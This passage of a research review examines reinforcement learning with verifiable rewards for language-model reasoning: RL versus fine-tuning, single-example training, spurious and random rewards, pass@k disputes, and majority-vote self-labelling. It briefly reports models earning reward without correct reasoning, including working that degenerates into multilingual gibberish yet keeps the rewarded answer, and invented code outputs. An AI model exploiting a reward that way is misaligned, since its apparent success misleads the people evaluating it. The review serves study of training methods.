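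Questions with few possible answers give poorer feedback. A model that reasons badly about a yes-or-no question will still be right about half the time, and training then strengthens the bad reasoning. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) describes this problem for multiple-choice questions. The problem should be worse for most of the logic tests in earlier sections than for sums, where a lucky guess is rare.

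### A card game with changed rules

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), which trains by reward, on an arithmetic game. The model sees four playing cards and must combine their values, using each card once, to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule.

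With the cards 2, 3, 9 and king, for example, the answer under the old rule is 2 + 3 + 9 + 10. Under the new rule the king counts as 13, so that sum would be 27, and a correct answer is (13 − 9) × 3 × 2. A model that still counts the king as 10 contradicts the rule in its prompt.

The researchers first fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on the game, then continued with either reward training or more fine-tuning, using equal computation. Under the new rule, reward training raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. The gap was much larger in a navigation task, where the model had learned to give compass directions and the test required "left" and "right". The share of correct steps rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reward training and fell to 1.3% with further fine-tuning.

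The title overstates the card game result. After reward training, the model still failed 85% of the time under the new rule, and fine-tuning lowered performance by more than reward training raised it. The feedback also gave the model more information than whether its answer was right or wrong. The model received 5 points for a correct equation and lost between 1 and 3 for different kinds of mistake, so using a number that wasn't on the cards carried a larger penalty than getting the wrong total. It could also try again after a message from the checker. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, reward training improved performance under the new rule by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.0 when they allowed ten.

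Reward training also depended on the fine-tuning that came before it. Without that stage, the model wrote long, unstructured replies from which the checker could not extract an answer, and every run failed. Reward training could not repair a model that had already overfitted to the old rule.

Later work suggests that the choice of examples explains part of the difference. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the fine-tuning data to try to close this gap, and notes that small models fine-tuned on a stronger model's answers have sometimes outperformed models trained by reward.

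### Training on a single problem

If reward training mostly strengthens methods a model already has, it may need very few problems. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, tested this with a single problem on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba had pretrained on a lot of mathematics. Training repeatedly on that problem raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%, as did training on a set of 1,209 problems that included it.

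Another problem, which asks for the speed of the wind from its pressure on a sail, worked nearly as well. Its answer is the cube root of 2048, about 12.70, but the answer key had 12.8, so the grader marked 12.7 wrong. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its attempts and 12.8 in only 6.3%. Correcting the key made little difference to the model's accuracy on other problems, so the model evidently did not improve by learning a fact about cube roots.

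Much of what the model learned was how to finish an answer. Before training, it put its final answer in the required box only 60% of the time on MATH-500, and it repeated itself at the end of about 40% of its replies. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on all 1,209 problems but rewarded any boxed answer, right or wrong, accuracy still reached 65.0%. So about 29 of the 38 points gained could come from a reward that ignores correctness. The remaining points suggest that rewarding right answers also improved the reasoning, although a single example in the prompt also had a large effect. Adding the sail problem and a solution to the prompt raised the untrained 7-billion-parameter version from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reward training on the same problem.

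Accuracy on other problems kept improving long after the model had learned to solve the training problem nearly every time. This is surprising, because a group of eight right answers has no effect. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to an extra term in the loss that encourages varied output and so causes an occasional mistake. A rare mistake has a strong effect because, when one answer in eight is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, while each right answer's is only +0.38.

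After more than a thousand further steps, the model's working on the training problem had become a mixture of correct calculation and gibberish in several languages. It still ended in the rewarded answer, so the reward did not discourage the gibberish. The model's working on the test problems remained readable.

The effect was much weaker in a model from another family. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score only from 40.8% to 45.8%, but training on the full set of 1,209 problems did no better. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a single well-chosen mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology, which is consistent with the model learning a general way of answering.

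### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and removed the connection between the reward and the truth. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began at 49.4% on MATH-500, with five kinds of reward:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
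| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

For the third row, the researchers used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer.

The gains came largely from a habit the model already had. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code and then made up the output, since it couldn't run the code. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Every reward made code more common at first, and with random rewards it eventually appeared in 95.6% of answers. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama didn't already have this habit. Random and incorrect rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

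Rewarding answers by coin toss can strengthen a habit, even though good and bad answers are equally likely to earn the reward. The final version of the paper attributes this to how GRPO limits its updates. The software makes several updates on each batch of answers, and it stops pushing a token's probability once that has changed by a set proportion. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise to 0.06 or fall to 0.04 before the pushing stops. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random pushes therefore don't cancel out, and common tokens tend to become more common. When the researchers removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement.

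Other researchers have proposed that test problems had leaked into the model's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that this happened with MATH-500 and the Qwen2.5 models. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which couldn't have leaked, only correct rewards led to steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to parts of the network that retrieve memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that leaked data are the whole explanation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue separately that several papers on reward training, including the one discussed here, measured gains against baseline scores that understated what the models could do before that training.

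These explanations can all be partly true, and none of them implies that correct rewards are useless. Shao and colleagues found that with correct rewards, the model used code more often at first, then less often as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language. That didn't happen with random or incorrect rewards. They also state in their revised abstract that gains from random rewards need not reflect a real improvement in ability. The experiment on new problems is the most relevant to arithmetic, and the correctness of the rewards mattered in that experiment.

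### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will usually look incapable of it if tested once, but it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 128 attempts (1 − 0.95¹²⁸ = 99.9%). To test whether reward training adds abilities, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore compared models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, with k as high as 1,024.

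The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on every benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. This included programming tasks, where lucky guesses are almost impossible. On one set of university-level science problems, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more problems before training than after it. In a separate training run, accuracy with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

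To rule out lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the working on the hardest grade-school math problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The original model was also quite likely to write the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. In contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original, however many attempts they were given.

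They conclude that current reward training makes models more reliable at what they can already do. The replies have mostly challenged how general this is:

- *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) found that ordinary reward training beat the original model at every k up to 1,024 on a hard competition, the AIME. On MATH-500 the original model overtook it, as Yue and colleagues would predict.
- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems. Some that had been unsolvable in 256 attempts became solvable, but training too long on problems the model already solved made others unsolvable. The total can therefore fall even while a model gains abilities.
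- *KARL* (2026) trained a model to work as an agent over many steps. With two attempts, it scored higher than the original model did with sixteen.
- Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared a reward for correct answers with training that only makes a model's likeliest answers likelier. On three small models, the second method gave limited gains, and the reward for correctness did considerably better.

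*What Broke & Why* (2026) contains the strongest recent statement for the other side and calls its result "decisive". After training, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1 points higher than the original with one attempt per problem, but solved fewer problems than the original with 64 attempts. The result is very weak evidence because the test had only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points.

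*KARL* is not a direct contradiction either, because its sixteen attempts are fewer than the original models usually needed to catch up. The study of overtraining weakens the general claim more, because it shows that pass@256 can fall for reasons unrelated to whether a model has learned something new. Reward training can probably add abilities, but the standard recipe seems to mostly improve reliability.

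This dispute matters less for easy facts than for hard mathematics. A model that answers 95 to 36+59 in most attempts already has the ability but lacks reliability, and both sides agree that reward training improves reliability.

### Agreement as the reward

When no answer key is available, majority voting over a model's own answers can replace it. *TTRL* (2025) introduced this method for unlabelled test questions. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1. This directly rewards consistency between repeated answers, but it rewards correct answers only when the most common answer is correct.

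Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters, so that her brother has seven sisters. A model answers the question about the brother eight times, says 7 three times and forgets Alice the other five times. The advantages are:

| Answer | Times given | With an answer key | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | 3 | +1.29 | −1.29 |
| 6 (wrong) | 5 | −0.77 | +0.77 |

The vote exactly reverses the reward signal. After the update, the model is more likely to answer 6, so 6 is more likely to win the next vote. Eventually all eight answers are 6 and training on this question stops. The model then gives the same wrong answer every time someone asks the question. Nezhurina and colleagues found that GPT-4's most common answer was wrong on some versions of this problem, so this training would have made it consistently wrong on those versions.

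*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same failure. It proposes tracking the size of each majority and how often the leading answer changes, and stepping in before the right answer disappears. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, which provides outside evidence that can overturn a popular mistake. This is easy for arithmetic because a calculator can serve as the tool, though it could also simply supply the answer key.

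Voting works well when most majorities are right. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, rewarding the majority answer gained 27.1 points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers, but random rewards also gained 21.4 on the same model. They also tested *TTRL* and training on a single problem, each on ten different models. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others.

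### Labels that fit together

Majority voting compares answers to a single question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) also uses the links between questions. Its method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels in which each label is easy to predict from the others and no two conflict.

In the version for large datasets, the model first labels every example. Where labels conflict, as when it marks both "36+59=95" and "36+59=94" as true, the software keeps the most probable consistent combination. It then divides the examples into several parts, keeping linked examples together. For each part, it trains a model on the other parts, uses that model to relabel the part, and again resolves any conflicts. Finally, it trains the model on the new labels and repeats the process.

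According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), this method has matched fine-tuning on correct labels. The paper's explanation is that a pretrained model already gives more probability to sets of answers that fit what people write, and that most such sets are true.

As with the consistency loss, consistency alone can't determine which of two conflicting labels is true. This method relies on the model's prior knowledge to decide, so it inherits the model's systematic mistakes. If the model gives "36+59=94" a higher probability than "36+59=95", the method labels the wrong equation as true, unless the labels on other sums make the right one more predictable.

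### What happens to linked questions

Chu, Wang, Shao, Yue and their colleagues all scored each question separately, so their results don't show whether a model contradicts itself less often on linked questions after reward training. The updates aren't designed to reduce such contradictions, because each group contains answers to a single prompt. GPT-5.4's mixed results with more reasoning don't show whether reward training helps either, since they come from two settings of the same trained model.

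The nearest evidence is about how often a model solves each problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed a 360-million-parameter model as it trained on grade-school problems, and found that GRPO pushed the success rate on each problem towards either 0 or 1. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in a larger model. After training, it solved more problems nearly every time, but there were also more that it never solved.

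Training on a right-or-wrong reward should reduce contradictions between repeated answers to one prompt, but it could increase or reduce contradictions between answers to linked prompts. Suppose a model answers 36+59 and 59+36 correctly half the time each, and the two results are independent. In half of all trials, exactly one answer is right, so the two contradict each other. If training raises both success rates to 1, the contradictions disappear, but if it raises one to 1 and lowers the other to 0, the model contradicts itself every time. The first outcome is more likely because the two sums share mechanisms for addition.

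Developers could also make the reward depend on the link, by asking both questions in one prompt and giving a reward only if both answers are right. But the more questions a prompt contains, the less often the model will get them all right. A model that gets each of five questions right 60% of the time, independently, would earn the reward in only 8% of its attempts. In more than half of its groups of eight attempts, it would earn no reward and so learn nothing.
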